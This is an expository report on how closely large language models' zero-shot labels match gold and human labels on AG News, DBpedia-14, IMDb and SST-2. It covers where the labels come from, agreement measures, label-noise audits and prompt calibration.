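# Language models as annotators: how closely their labels match human labels on news topics, film reviews and entity types

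## The datasets, their labels and the measures of agreement

Text annotation means attaching labels from a fixed list to pieces of text, such as a topic to a news story, "positive" or "negative" to a film review, or "company" or "village" to an encyclopedia entry. For a long time, research assistants, subject experts and paid workers on crowdsourcing sites did nearly all of it by hand. Engineers train classifiers on the labels, and social scientists count them to learn, for instance, how much of a newspaper's coverage concerns business. Researchers also hold some back as an answer key for scoring other labellers, human or machine. They call the label treated as correct in a dataset the gold label.

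A large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge quantities of text to predict what comes next, can do an annotator's job from a written instruction. The user supplies the text and the permitted labels, asks for one of them and records the reply. The set-up is called zero-shot if the prompt contains no labelled examples and few-shot if it contains a few. Replacing an annotator this way assumes that whoever uses the labels will get the same results as with human ones. The usual evidence for this assumption is a score on a public dataset, very often AG News, IMDb, DBpedia-14 or SST-2. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, uses these four and calls them canonical. The makers of three of them employed no annotators and copied labels that already existed, so a high score on those three cannot by itself show that a model labels text as well as an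 annotator would.

### Where the gold labels come from

The sizes below are those in the papers that introduced the datasets.

| Dataset | Text | Classes | Training / test items | Source of the gold label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | Title and short description of a news story | 4 | 120,000 / 7,600 | News category |
| DBpedia-14 | Title and abstract of a Wikipedia article | 14 | 560,000 / 70,000 | Class in an ontology |
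| IMDb | Film review | 2 | 25,000 / 25,000 | The reviewer's star rating |
| SST-2 | Sentence from a film review | 2 | 6,920 / 1,821, plus 872 for development | Ratings by paid readers |

In *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015) built AG News and DBpedia-14 to train networks that read text one character at a time, because these networks needed far more labelled text than most open collections held. For AG News, they took a corpus of 496,835 categorized articles from more than 2,000 news sources, kept the four largest categories (World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech) and drew the same number of articles from each.

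A catalogue entry on Google Dataset Search traces the AG News corpus to comeToMyHead, an academic news search engine launched in July 2004. *The Anatomy of a News Search Engine* (Gulli, 2005) describes the engine under another name, Velthune, and explains how it categorised stories. News sources had already assigned categories by hand to a fairly large part of the feed. The engine used those stories to train a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical method that works from the words in a text, and the classifier then sorted the rest. The classifier therefore probably assigned some of the AG News gold labels, but neither paper gives a figure.

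The engine's filing system also explains labels that look odd. Its thirteen categories mixed subjects (Health, Business) with places (Europe, U.S.) and prominence (Top News). *Ranking a Stream of News* (Del Corso, Gullí and Romani, 2005) lists headlines that the engine held under some of them. World includes "Israeli Airstrike Kills Hamas Militant" but also "Man Opens Fire at Mo. Manufacturing Plant", which is about a shooting in Missouri. "Pot Charge May Be Dropped Against Anthony" is under Sports because the man in question played basketball. A careful reader given only the four class names could easily file the last two elsewhere. The database layout on the University of Pisa's *AG corpus of news articles* page also makes the category part of each record's key, along with the source and the web address. One article could therefore appear in the corpus twice under two categories, and the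 description of AG News mentions no step to remove such pairs.

Metadata labels are gold labels that somebody copied from information already accompanying the text, without an annotator reading the text to assign them. DBpedia-14 is the purest example. DBpedia is a volunteer project that extracts structured facts from Wikipedia, and its ontology is a scheme of types of thing. According to *Text Understanding from Scratch* (Zhang and LeCun, 2015), an earlier version of the same work, people built that ontology by hand around the most common infoboxes, the panels of facts beside Wikipedia articles. People therefore used judgement to design the classes, but nobody read the 630,000 abstracts one at a time to label them.

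The fourteen classes are company, educational institution, artist, athlete, office holder, means of transportation, building, natural place, village, animal, plant, album, film and written work. A typical item would be the title and opening lines of an article about a river, with the gold label "natural place". Zhang and colleagues chose classes that do not overlap, so a labeller avoids most of the hard decisions that a full ontology would require. They also made the classes equal in size. DBpedia held 268,104 usable athletes and 47,417 office holders, and the dataset contains 45,000 of each.

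For IMDb, the metadata is the reviewer's own score. Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis*, collected 50,000 reviews from the Internet Movie Database, where users score films from 1 to 10. They labeled reviews with scores of 4 or lower as negative and those with scores of 7 or higher as positive. Each review's file name includes its score. For example, the notes that accompany the data, *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, list a positive test review named "200_8.txt", which is review number 200, rated 8 out of 10. Maas and colleagues allowed at most 30 reviews per film and put different films in the training and test halves, because reviews of the same film tend to have similar scores and a classifier could otherwise do well by memorizing character names.

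A star rating records what the reviewer thought of the film, which is slightly different from what the review conveys. A reviewer who loved a film might give it an 8 and still spend four paragraphs on its flaws. Borgholt, Simonsen and Hovy (2015), in *The Rating Game*, object that researchers treat labels from authors and labels from paid readers as interchangeable, although readers who guess a rating from the text sometimes miss it by several steps. Gosai, De and colleagues (2026), in *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews*, similarly complain that a rating often masks the reasons for it.

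Leaving out the 5s and 6s gives IMDb cleaner labels but makes it an easier test, because accuracy is measured only on reviews by people with a clear opinion. Zhang and LeCun did the same with a set of Amazon reviews, dropping every three-star review because some of those texts are neither clearly positive nor clearly negative. They cited earlier studies in which people agreed on the polarity of arbitrary text only about 60% to 80% of the time. Most annotation projects include lukewarm reviews and have an uneven mix of ratings. In the Amazon collection, five-star reviews made up about 60% of the total.

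SST-2 is the exception among the four, and its makers built it partly because they were dissatisfied with metadata labels. In *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) started from 10,662 snippets of Rotten Tomatoes reviews, already labelled "fresh" for positive or "rotten" for negative. One of the fresh snippets reads, "Ultimately feels empty and unsatisfying, like swallowing a Communion wafer without the wine." Socher and colleagues explain in the supplement to their paper that the snippet got its label from the full review, which had given the film three stars out of five.

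They therefore split the snippets into 11,855 sentences, broke the sentences into grammatical phrases, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, to read and rate all 215,154 phrases. Three workers rated each phrase on a slider with 25 positions, from very negative to very positive. The phrases came in random order so that surrounding text would not influence the ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever" averaged 0.93, while "Light, cute and forgettable", which had the same positive label before, averaged 0.6. The instructions called the task highly subjective and told workers that "we don't have a right answer in mind". Each gold label here combines a few readers' ratings, which is much closer than the old label to what people usually mean by annotation.

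SST-2 is the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. It leaves out the neutral sentences, which were about a fifth of the total. Two published scores on "SST-2" or "AG News" may not be based on the same items. The original two-class set has 9,613 sentences, while the SST-2 in Valdes Gonzalez's comparison has 67,349 items because it includes phrases as well as whole sentences. That comparison also uses half of the AG News and IMDb test sets and a tenth of DBpedia's.

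### Three comparisons that look like one

Researchers compare an LLM's labels with gold labels, the labels of human readers, and the output of other trained models. Discussions of whether LLMs can replace annotators often don't distinguish between these comparisons.

Agreement with the gold label, the score usually reported, measures how well a model can infer a news category (AG News) or a star rating (IMDb) from the text. A mismatch may come from a model error or from label noise, meaning a gold label that is wrong or that the text does not support. If 3% of the gold labels in a two-class dataset contradicted their texts, a reader who made no errors would score 97%, and a model that scored 98% would have to match some of the wrong labels.

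Comparing an LLM with a human annotator requires giving people the same texts and instructions as the model. The agreement between two people is then the benchmark. If the model agrees with one person as often as another person does, it does the annotator's job about as well, regardless of the gold label. SST-2 comes closest to including this comparison, but its gold label pools the opinions of three workers, and any one of them would sometimes have disagreed with it.

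The remaining comparison is with a fine-tuned encoder. An encoder such as BERT or RoBERTa is a smaller language model that converts text into numbers. Researchers add a classification layer and train the whole model on thousands of the dataset's gold labels. Valdes Gonzalez fine-tuned three encoders and compared them with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were given only a prompt. The comparison is reasonable because the aim was to advise companies on which system to run, given accuracy, delay and cost.

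An encoder's score is no substitute for a human baseline, because the encoder is trained on the dataset's own labels. On AG News, it sees 120,000 examples of how one search engine filed its stories. If the search engine usually filed shootings in Missouri under World, the encoder learns that pattern. A person given only the headline and the four class names cannot infer this pattern, and neither can a zero-shot LLM. The encoder can therefore outscore both without reading any better than either. An LLM that scores three points below an encoder on AG News might be worse than a human annotator, equal to one, or better.

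### Accuracy, macro-F1 and kappa

All the usual measures of agreement are calculated from a confusion matrix, a table of how often each gold class received each assigned label. This one uses invented counts for a model that labels 1,000 news stories, 250 from each AG News class.

| Gold label | Assigned World | Assigned Sports | Assigned Business | Assigned Sci/Tech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 228 | 4 | 10 | 8 |
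| Sports | 3 | 246 | 0 | 1 |
| Business | 9 | 1 | 217 | 23 |
| Sci/Tech | 6 | 1 | 20 | 223 |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, holds the matches. Accuracy is the share of items on it (914 of 1,000, or 91.4%). The other cells show the errors, and half of the 86 errors are confusions between Business and Sci/Tech. A researcher could therefore use these labels almost unchanged to study sports coverage, but not to study technology companies. The column totals show how often the model assigned each label. It assigned Business 247 times, close to the true 250, because it gave 33 business stories other labels but labelled 30 other stories Business.

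Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, so every class counts equally. For each class, precision is the share of assigned labels that were right (for Business, 217 of 247, or 87.9%), and recall is the share of gold items that the model labeled correctly (217 of 250, or 86.8%). The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either one is low. It is 0.873 for Business and 0.980 for Sports. Macro-F1 over the four classes is 0.914, the same as the accuracy to three decimals. Macro-F1 and accuracy rarely differ by much on balanced data with errors spread fairly evenly.

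Accuracy and macro-F1 can differ widely when one class dominates. If 900 of 1,000 reviews are positive, a labeller that marks them all positive without reading them has an accuracy of 90%. Its F1 is 0.947 for the positive class and zero for the negative class, so its macro-F1, the mean of the two, is 0.474.

Cohen's kappa approaches the same problem by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

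kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two labellers would agree if each kept their own label frequencies but assigned the labels at random. It is calculated by multiplying the two labellers' shares for each class and adding up the products. If 90% of the human labels are positive, a labeller that marks everything positive has a chance agreement of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. This equals its observed agreement, so its kappa is 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement.

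When the gold classes are equally large, chance agreement is one divided by the number of classes, however the model distributes its own labels. For the matrix above it is 0.25, so kappa is (0.914 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.885. IMDb has two balanced classes, so chance agreement is 0.5, and an accuracy of 96.5% gives a kappa of (0.965 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.93.

On balanced data, kappa is 1 minus the product of the error rate and a factor that depends on the number of classes: 2 for two classes, 4/3 for four and 14/13 for fourteen. An accuracy of 95% therefore gives a kappa of 0.90 on IMDb, 0.93 on AG News and 0.95 on DBpedia-14. Each error lowers kappa most on IMDb because random guessing would get half of the labels right.

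Kappa is also symmetric between the two labellers, so swapping the rows and columns of the matrix doesn't change it. This makes it suitable for comparing a model with a human reader, or two human readers with each other, when neither set of labels is assumed to be correct.

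## How well people reproduce the gold labels

To judge whether a model labels AG News as well as people do, we need to know how people score on the same stories. *NoisyAG-News* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) measured this by having 60 non-experts label 50,000 stories from the training set, 12,500 per class. The annotators worked in three groups of 20. Each group divided the whole set among its members, so every story has labels from three people, and each person labelled about 2,500 stories.

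The three groups matched the gold label on 77.2%, 76.6% and 78.7% of the stories. A majority vote of the three labels matched it on about 80%. At least one of the three labels matched the gold label on about 90% of stories, and all three matched it on about 62%.

A majority vote removes mistakes that only one person makes, so a gain of two or three points means that most mismatches with the gold labels were not individual slips. Agreement between annotators also suggests this. Two annotators gave a story the same label 79% of the time (kappa 0.72), but they would have agreed on at most 65% of stories if they had departed from the gold labels independently. A typical annotator's kappa with the gold labels works out at about 0.70, so annotators agreed with the dataset about as often as they agreed with one another.

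On roughly 6% or more of AG News stories, all three annotators independently chose the same label, but it differed from the gold label. Pairs of annotators agreed 79% of the time on average. When three people split over a story, at most one of the three possible pairs agrees, so all three must have agreed on at least 68% of the stories to reach that average. They unanimously chose the gold label on only about 62%.

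The mismatches were concentrated in Business and Sci/Tech. Annotators agreed with the gold labels most often on Sports, and on most World stories too. They labeled many Business stories as World, and many Sci/Tech stories as World or Business. In Business and Sci/Tech, stories with one dissenting label were nearly as common as stories with three identical labels. The class names make this confusion likely, since a story about a foreign company's results could plausibly be World or Business, and the names don't show which takes priority.

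Individual annotators handled doubtful Business stories differently. Huang and colleagues checked a 5% sample of the work of each of four people. Annotator A found 92.8% of the Business stories, but only 53.0% of the stories that A called Business had that gold label. Annotator B found 29.4% of the Business stories, with a precision of 83.3%. A put doubtful stories on the border between Business and Sci/Tech into Business, while B put them into World. Each sample had about 125 stories, or some 30 per class, so the exact percentages are rough, but the 63-point difference in recall is far too large to be chance.

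An experiment with encoder models confirms that the annotators' departures from the gold labels follow the content of the stories. Huang and colleagues trained five encoders on the majority-vote labels, about 20% of which differ from the gold labels, and tested them on the original AG News test set. The models scored between 85.8% and 86.9%, compared with 93.4% to 93.9% after training on gold labels. When the researchers instead changed 20% of the gold labels at random, the models still scored about 92% to 93%. They did nearly as well when the random changes matched the rates at which annotators confused one class with another. Random errors largely cancel out in training, but the annotators had given similar stories similar non-gold labels, and the models learned that pattern.

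### Why another check found almost no errors in AG News

*Noise Learning for Text Classification* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) puts the label noise in AG News at 0.61%. That figure seems hard to reconcile with the finding that 60 people chose a label other than the gold one more than a fifth of the time.

Part of the difference comes from how noise is defined. Liu and colleagues call a label fatal noise if at least 90% of annotators agree on a different one, and inexact noise if 60% to 90% do. They call an item ambiguous if no label reaches 60% agreement. AG News had 0.00% fatal, 0.12% inexact and 0.49% ambiguous noise. Under these rules, one annotator's mistake cannot make a label noisy, whereas every mistake lowers the 77% to 79% in *NoisyAG-News*.

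However, the definition explains very little of the gap, because the majority vote in *NoisyAG-News* is almost the same test. Two votes out of three is 67%, which is above Liu and colleagues' lower threshold. By that standard, Huang and colleagues' annotators rejected about 20% of the gold labels, and Liu and colleagues' rejected 0.12%.

Sampling chance cannot explain the difference either. Liu and colleagues do not report how many AG News stories their annotators read, but their percentages would fit one inexact and four ambiguous items in a sample of about 820, or the same proportions in a larger one. In a random sample of 820, a rejection rate of 20% would produce about 160 rejected labels. Only a sample chosen for its easy stories could reduce that number to one, and nothing in the paper suggests that the stories were chosen this way.

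The remaining possible explanations are the instructions and the annotators. Neither paper reproduces the wording that annotators saw for AG News, but the examples that Liu and colleagues print list a "source label" beside a "checked label", which suggests that annotators were reviewing existing labels. A story about the discovery of salty water on Mars changed from World to Sci/Tech. Another, about drug companies and a technical standards group, changed from Sci/Tech to "Sci/Tech and Business", so annotators could evidently give two labels. Someone who is asked whether "World" is acceptable for a report on a foreign merger will often say yes, but may well choose Business if asked to pick one of four classes. Asking people to pick a class can therefore count more labels as wrong, because it includes labels that they would accept but would not have chosen themselves.

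This is the most likely explanation, but the annotators may also have differed in skill or care. Liu and colleagues derived the 90% and 60% thresholds from the results of ten hotel-management experts who labelled Chinese hotel reviews, but they do not identify who checked AG News. Huang and colleagues do not report their annotators' first language, which matters because the stories are English-language news from 2004, full of abbreviations and American names. Fatigue seems to have had little effect. Between a pilot on 4,000 stories and the full set, kappa fell from 0.75 to 0.72, and accuracy fell by about a point in two groups but rose by two points in the third.

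The 77% to 79% figure is the better comparison for a zero-shot model, because the model also has to choose one class without seeing the gold label. It comes from ordinary annotators who labeled thousands of stories. Experts with a written rule for stories that fit two classes would probably do better.

### Readers and the ratings of film reviews

Film reviews leave less room for competing conventions, since everyone understands "positive" and "negative", but the text may not convey what the reviewer thought. Borgholt and colleagues tested this by asking readers to guess the reviewer's rating from 1 to 10. They collected 2,000 IMDb reviews from 200 reviewers, removed those that mentioned the rating in the text, and set others aside as test questions. Five crowd workers rated each of the remaining 1,629. Three trained annotators, two of whom also wrote the paper, rated a subset of 317, and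 the study compares readers with reviewers only on that subset.

The mean of the readers' ratings differed from the author's rating by 0.96 points on average, for both crowd workers and trained annotators. About 80% of the mean ratings were exact or one point off, and just over 5% were more than two points off. Individual readers did somewhat worse, with an average error of 1.15 points for crowd workers and 1.05 for trained annotators. A few crowd workers were off by nine points, the largest error the scale allows, and one trained annotator was off by eight.

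Readers were again closer to each other than to the gold label. The mean ratings of the two groups differed by only 0.71 points. Authors gave many more 1s and 10s than readers guessed, possibly because an unsure reader can avoid a large error by choosing a middling number. The crowd workers had a financial reason to do this, since the researchers dropped anyone who came within two points of the author's rating on fewer than 70% of the test questions. That rule also removed the workers who matched authors least, so the crowd's results look slightly better than they would have without it.

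The two-class IMDb labels are easier to reproduce than exact ratings. The dataset leaves out reviews rated 5 or 6, so a reader mislabels a review only by misjudging its rating by about two points or more in the wrong direction, such as taking a 7 for a 5 or a 4 for a 6. A reader who takes a 10 for a 7 still labels the review positive. Readers' error rate on the two-class labels should therefore be well below 20%, the share of mean ratings that were two or more points off.

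Borgholt and colleagues also found that the crowd workers' ratings were easier to learn from. A simple regression on word counts predicted the authors' ratings with an error of 1.66 points when trained on those ratings, and 1.60 when trained on the crowd workers' ratings. The model is obsolete and the difference is small, but it fits the idea that part of an author's rating is not in the text.

Martins, Vaz-de-Melo and Santos (2021), in *Why Do Document-Level Polarity Classifiers Fail?*, measured directly how well people reproduce polarity labels. They used reviews from Metacritic, which shows reviewers whether their score counts as positive, mixed or negative, and excluded those with mixed scores. Two annotators marked each review positive or negative and stated whether they were confident. If they disagreed on either point, a third annotator read the review and the majority decided. The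 researchers called a review neutral if the majority was not confident, and discrepant if the majority was confident but contradicted the score.

The researchers found 198 neutral and 64 discrepant reviews among 1,200, or 22% together. This overstates the share in reviews generally, because 400 of the 1,200 came from a sample that deliberately included many reviews BERT had misclassified. The other 800 were split evenly between professional critics and ordinary users, and between positive and negative reviews. Of these, 100 were neutral and 28 discrepant, or 16% together.

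Critics' reviews were neutral more often than users' reviews (17.3% against 7.8%) and discrepant more often (5.8% against 1.3%). The critics' texts on Metacritic are excerpts averaging 26 words, while the users' reviews average 100. Critics also rely more on irony and on knowledge the reader may not have. Twenty of the critics' 23 discrepant reviews had positive scores. One consists of the words "Thoroughly predictable from start to finish." According to Martins and colleagues, such mismatches often occur when a critic gives an acclaimed film a good but imperfect score and spends the review explaining what was missing.

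The table gives the accuracy of the human majority and of three models on the balanced sample. C-LSTM and CNN-GRU are older neural networks. All three models were trained on other Metacritic reviews and their scores. The last row is calculated from the rows above it.

| Type of review | Reviews | Human majority | BERT | C-LSTM | CNN-GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, and agrees with the score | 672 | 100% | 94% | 91% | 91% |
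| Neutral | 100 | 78% | 76% | 76% | 73% |
| Discrepant | 28 | 0% | 45% | 55% | 52% |
| All | 800 | 94% | 90% | 88% | 87% |

The 100% and the 0% in the human column are true by definition, because the researchers sorted the reviews by the human answers. Only the 78% on neutral reviews and the overall 94% are informative. The 94% is for a majority of up to three people. The first two annotators agreed on polarity 91% of the time (kappa 0.82), so one person would probably score a little lower than the majority.

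The discrepant row shows how a model's accuracy can improve relative to people's without the model reading better. It covers 28 reviews that a confident human majority read as the opposite of their score. The models still matched the score about half the time, though the exact rates mean little with so few reviews. Each match raised the model's accuracy, even though the human answer was more reasonable judging by the text alone.

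IMDb reviews resemble the users' reviews more than the critics' excerpts. Annotators were right on 78% of neutral reviews overall. If that rate held for the users' 31 neutral reviews, they missed about 7 of them as well as all 5 discrepant reviews, for about 12 errors in 400 reviews, or 97% accuracy. The same calculation gives about 90% for the critics' excerpts, which are the closest match to the Rotten Tomatoes snippets behind SST-2. This lower figure helps explain why SST-2 uses readers' ratings in place of the original labels.

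### Wrong labels in IMDb and DBpedia

Other researchers have searched for the wrong labels themselves. Rereading all 25,000 reviews in the IMDb test set would be expensive, so Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a program to pick out suspicious ones. They trained a simple text classifier and applied a method called confident learning, which uses the classifier's predicted probabilities to estimate how many labels in each class are wrong. The method then flags about that many items, starting with those whose gold label has the lowest predicted probability relative to the alternative. It flagged 1,310 reviews.

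Five workers on Mechanical Turk then judged each flagged review. Northcutt and colleagues counted the gold label as an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. By this rule, 725 labels were wrong, or 2.9% of the test set. A majority agreed on what the label should have been in only 173 of those cases. The other 552 had no majority for any answer, so they are more like Martins and colleagues' neutral reviews than plain mistakes.

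Some of that disagreement came from the workers. In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) noticed that workers in the earlier protocol spent about five seconds on each review and agreed with each other barely more often than they would by chance. They gave the same 1,310 reviews to new workers who had passed a qualification test, inserted questions with known answers, and removed people who failed them. The number of errors fell to 541. On 50 IMDb reviews that experts also judged, labels from the new protocol matched the experts' 41 times, compared with 33 for the old one.

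Chong and colleagues then looked for label errors with DeBERTa, a stronger encoder. They fine-tuned several copies, averaged their predictions, and took the 1,310 reviews whose gold labels had the lowest average probability. Workers rejected 909 of those labels, including a negative label on a review that ends "Definitely would recommend."

| Check of 1,310 IMDb test reviews | Labels rejected | With an agreed replacement | Rejected labels as a share of all 25,000 |
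|---|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues | 725 | 173 | 2.9% |
| Chong and colleagues, same reviews, screened workers | 541 | 183 | 2.2% |
| Chong and colleagues, better detector | 909 | 328 | 3.6% |

The best of these estimates, 3.6%, is a lower bound, because the workers judged only reviews in the two flagged sets, which together cover at most 2,620 of the 25,000. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs, Northcutt and colleagues also had experts check images that the program had not flagged. Of those, 16% had wrong labels, which raised the estimated error rate from about 6% to about 20%. IMDb probably has fewer hidden errors because it has two classes instead of a thousand, but no comparable check exists for it.

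DBpedia-14 appears to have no published human audit. The closest is Yao and Barbosa's *Typing Errors in Factual Knowledge Graphs* (2021), which checked the types assigned to things in DBpedia itself, the much larger collection from which DBpedia-14 takes its labels. They estimate that 27% of the types are wrong even at the broadest level, with a margin of about 3.6 points. At finer levels, the error rate was below 15% for mayors and governors but 73% for programming languages. One error they cite classifies Canada as a musical artist as well as a country.

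The 27% does not apply to DBpedia-14. Yao and Barbosa used a later edition of DBpedia, from 2016, and sampled evenly across 17 broad types, one of which was a catch-all for rare ones. Zhang and colleagues picked 14 non-overlapping classes for DBpedia-14, including well-defined ones such as village, album and athlete. The noise in DBpedia-14 could therefore be far lower. If a labeller that has never seen the gold labels matches 98% of them, at most about 2% can be wrong, apart from errors the labeller happens to share.

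### The ceiling that label noise sets

If a share e of the gold labels is wrong, a perfect annotator scores 1 − e. For IMDb, where e is 3.6%, the score is 96.4%.

To see how many wrong labels a higher-scoring labeller must have matched, let c be the share of correct gold labels that the labeller matches, and m the share of wrong ones:

score = c × (1 − e) + m × e

Since c cannot exceed 1, m must be at least (score − (1 − e)) / e. To score 99% on IMDb, a labeller would have to match at least 659 of the 909 labels that Chong and colleagues' workers rejected, even if it made no mistakes on the other reviews. Such a labeller has probably learned the dataset's errors or conventions, either from training on labels of the same kind or from the test labels themselves.

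A score slightly above 1 − e is weaker evidence, because many of the rejected labels belong to unclear texts. The workers did not agree on any label for 581 of the 909 reviews. A perfect reader who has to answer "positive" or "negative" would in effect be guessing on those and would match about half of their gold labels by luck. This raises a perfect reader's expected score from 96.4% to about 97.5%, though undetected errors would lower it again. Differences between labellers that all score around 97% on IMDb are therefore weak evidence of which one reads best.

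Northcutt and colleagues found models matching wrong labels in this way, although only in image classification. They ranked 34 trained models on just the ImageNet pictures whose labels people had agreed to correct. NASNet, a large network, came first against the original wrong labels and 29th against the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first. The rankings on the full test set hardly changed, because the corrected pictures were a small part of it. One explanation they offer is that large models are better at fitting all the patterns in their training data, including consistent mistakes.

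On AG News the formula gives no usable ceiling, because estimates of e, the share of wrong gold labels, run from 0.61% to about 20%. A perfect reader would score 99.4% under the lowest estimate and about 80% under the highest. The encoders that Huang and colleagues trained on gold labels scored at least 93.4%. If the majority label from their annotators were always right, and the test set had the same share of wrong labels as the stories the annotators read, those encoders would have to reproduce at least two thirds of the wrong labels. Some of the 20% must be the annotators' own errors, so the true share of wrong labels is lower, but nobody has measured how much lower.

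A zero-shot model that scored 88% on AG News would be about ten points above a typical annotator in *NoisyAG-News* and about five points below a fine-tuned encoder. Its lead over the annotators could come from closer reading or from familiarity with how news sites categorize their stories.

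## How a language model turns a text into a label

A zero-shot model's label depends on the text, the wording of the prompt and how a program reads the answer. An AG News story headlined "GM, Daimler Go Green" can illustrate the process. Its description reads, "Team-up will help the companies compete and fill gaps in both firms' portfolios." *The Benefits of Label-Description Training for Zero-Shot Text Classification* (Gao, Ghosh and Gimpel, 2023) reports that a zero-shot model labelled the story Sci/Tech, while the gold label is Business.

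### From the prompt to the stored label

A typical prompt contains an instruction, the permitted labels, the required answer format and the text to be labelled. For the GM story, the instruction might be to choose the article's topic, and the labels would be World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. Only the text changes from one story to the next. *Magic Words or Methodical Work?* (McLaren, Cross and colleagues, 2026) uses a template for political texts that starts with a definition of the concept, lists the options, and requires the answer in JSON, a format that programs can read easily. In that format, the correct answer for the GM story would be {"response": "Business"}.

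The model breaks the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives nearly the same answer every time. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often unlikely tokens come up.

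A parser then extracts the label from the answer. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, searched plain-text answers for the permitted labels because models sometimes put a bullet point or the word "Answer:" before the label. They searched for the longest labels first so that the parser would not record "very positive" as "positive". But a search can also find a label in a refusal. If a model refuses to classify "this business dispute", a parser that doesn't check for refusals would record "business" as the label.

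Some answers contain no permitted label, either because the model refused or because it gave a label outside the permitted set, such as "Automotive". Researchers score these answers differently. Cook and Song counted them as wrong. Plaza-del-Arco, Nozza and Hovy (2023), in *Leveraging Label Variation in Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Text Classification*, replaced them with the most common class. Walshe, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Labelling with Open-source LLMs using Dynamic Label Schema Integration*, let their system leave some texts unlabelled and excluded those texts from the F1 score.

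Suppose a model gives usable answers for 980 of 1,000 AG News stories, and 900 of those answers match the gold label. Its accuracy is 90.0% if the researcher counts the other 20 stories as wrong and 91.8% if the researcher drops them. Assigning all 20 to one class would get about five right by chance, which would make the accuracy 90.5%. The choice of method could reverse the ranking of two models with similar accuracy.

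Unusable answers used to be much more common. In 2023 experiments by Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, the early model Alpaca gave labels outside the list for half the texts in a five-topic task, and for 91% of the French texts. In Cook and Song's tests of Google's Gemma 4 models, 0.22% of the smallest model's answers were unusable, and 0.01% of the largest model's.

### Generating a label or comparing probabilities

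Instead of parsing a generated answer, a program can calculate how probable each of the four labels is as a continuation of the prompt and store the most probable one. The result is always one of the four labels, even if the model gives some other text a higher probability.

Labels that take several tokens complicate the comparison. A label's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it, so longer labels tend to get lower probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, found that Llama 3.1 chose short labels such as "Health" and "Sports" far too often on a set of Yahoo questions. AG News has the same problem on a small scale. They report that its labels average 1.5 tokens with a standard deviation of 0.87, which implies that three labels took one token each and the fourth,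 presumably Sci/Tech, took three.

Averaging over the tokens creates the opposite problem. Suppose "Business" has a probability of 0.50, and the three tokens of "Sci/Tech" have probabilities of 0.30, 0.98 and 0.98. The product for Sci/Tech is 0.29, so Business scores higher. The geometric mean, which corrects for length, is 0.66, so Sci/Tech scores higher, but only because "/Tech" is almost certain to follow "Sci" whatever the story is about.

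The two ways of reading an answer are about equally accurate. Cook and Song tested eleven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on five datasets. The datasets had between 3 and 151 labels and did not include AG News. On average across nine of the models, leaving out the two small Llama models, generated labels matched the gold label 72.4% of the time, and the most probable labels 72.3% of the time. Using letters such as A, B and C in place of the label names lowered accuracy to about 67% with either method.

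Comparing the probabilities of different labels usually requires an open-weight model. Valdes Gonzalez notes that commercial services typically return a label without comparable probabilities for the alternatives. Valdes Gonzalez's prompts to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 specified the label set and the answer format.

### Why a model can favour a label before it reads the text

A language model assigns some labels a higher probability than others whatever the text is. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues showed this with GPT-3 in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) by replacing the text with "N/A". The prompt contained one negative and one positive example, so an unbiased model would have given each label a probability of 50%, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%.

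Researchers identified three causes of GPT-3's bias toward certain labels, two of which occur only when the prompt contains examples. GPT-3 tended to repeat labels that were frequent among the examples, and labels that came near the end of the prompt. After three positive examples followed by one negative one, a small version of GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of film-review sentences negative. Reversing the order of two examples lowered its accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%.

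The remaining cause, which also affects zero-shot prompts, is that words common in the training data are more probable as answers. This helps explain why GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist" on DBpedia, even though the classes are the same size.

Contextual calibration, the correction that Zhao and colleagues proposed, divides each label's probability by its probability on an empty input:

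calibrated score = p(label | text) / p(label | empty input)

Dividing each score by the sum of the scores turns them back into probabilities, without changing which label comes first. Here is the calculation for the GM story, with invented probabilities:

| | World | Sports | Business | Sci/Tech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability with the GM story | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Probability with an empty input | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
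| First row divided by second row | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.52 | 0.94 |
| Rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.26 |

Before calibration, the label is Sci/Tech. But the model gave Sci/Tech 0.50 even without a story. Adding the story lowered that slightly and raised Business from 0.25 to 0.38, so the calibrated label is Business.

Calibration, a simple rescaling that reduces a model's preference for certain labels, raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 on AG News from 43.9% to 73.9% when the prompt included no examples. The model had not changed, so that preference caused at least 30 percentage points of its error. The AG News prompt probably made the preference worse, because it contained only the word "Article", the story and the word "Answer", with no instruction or list of labels.

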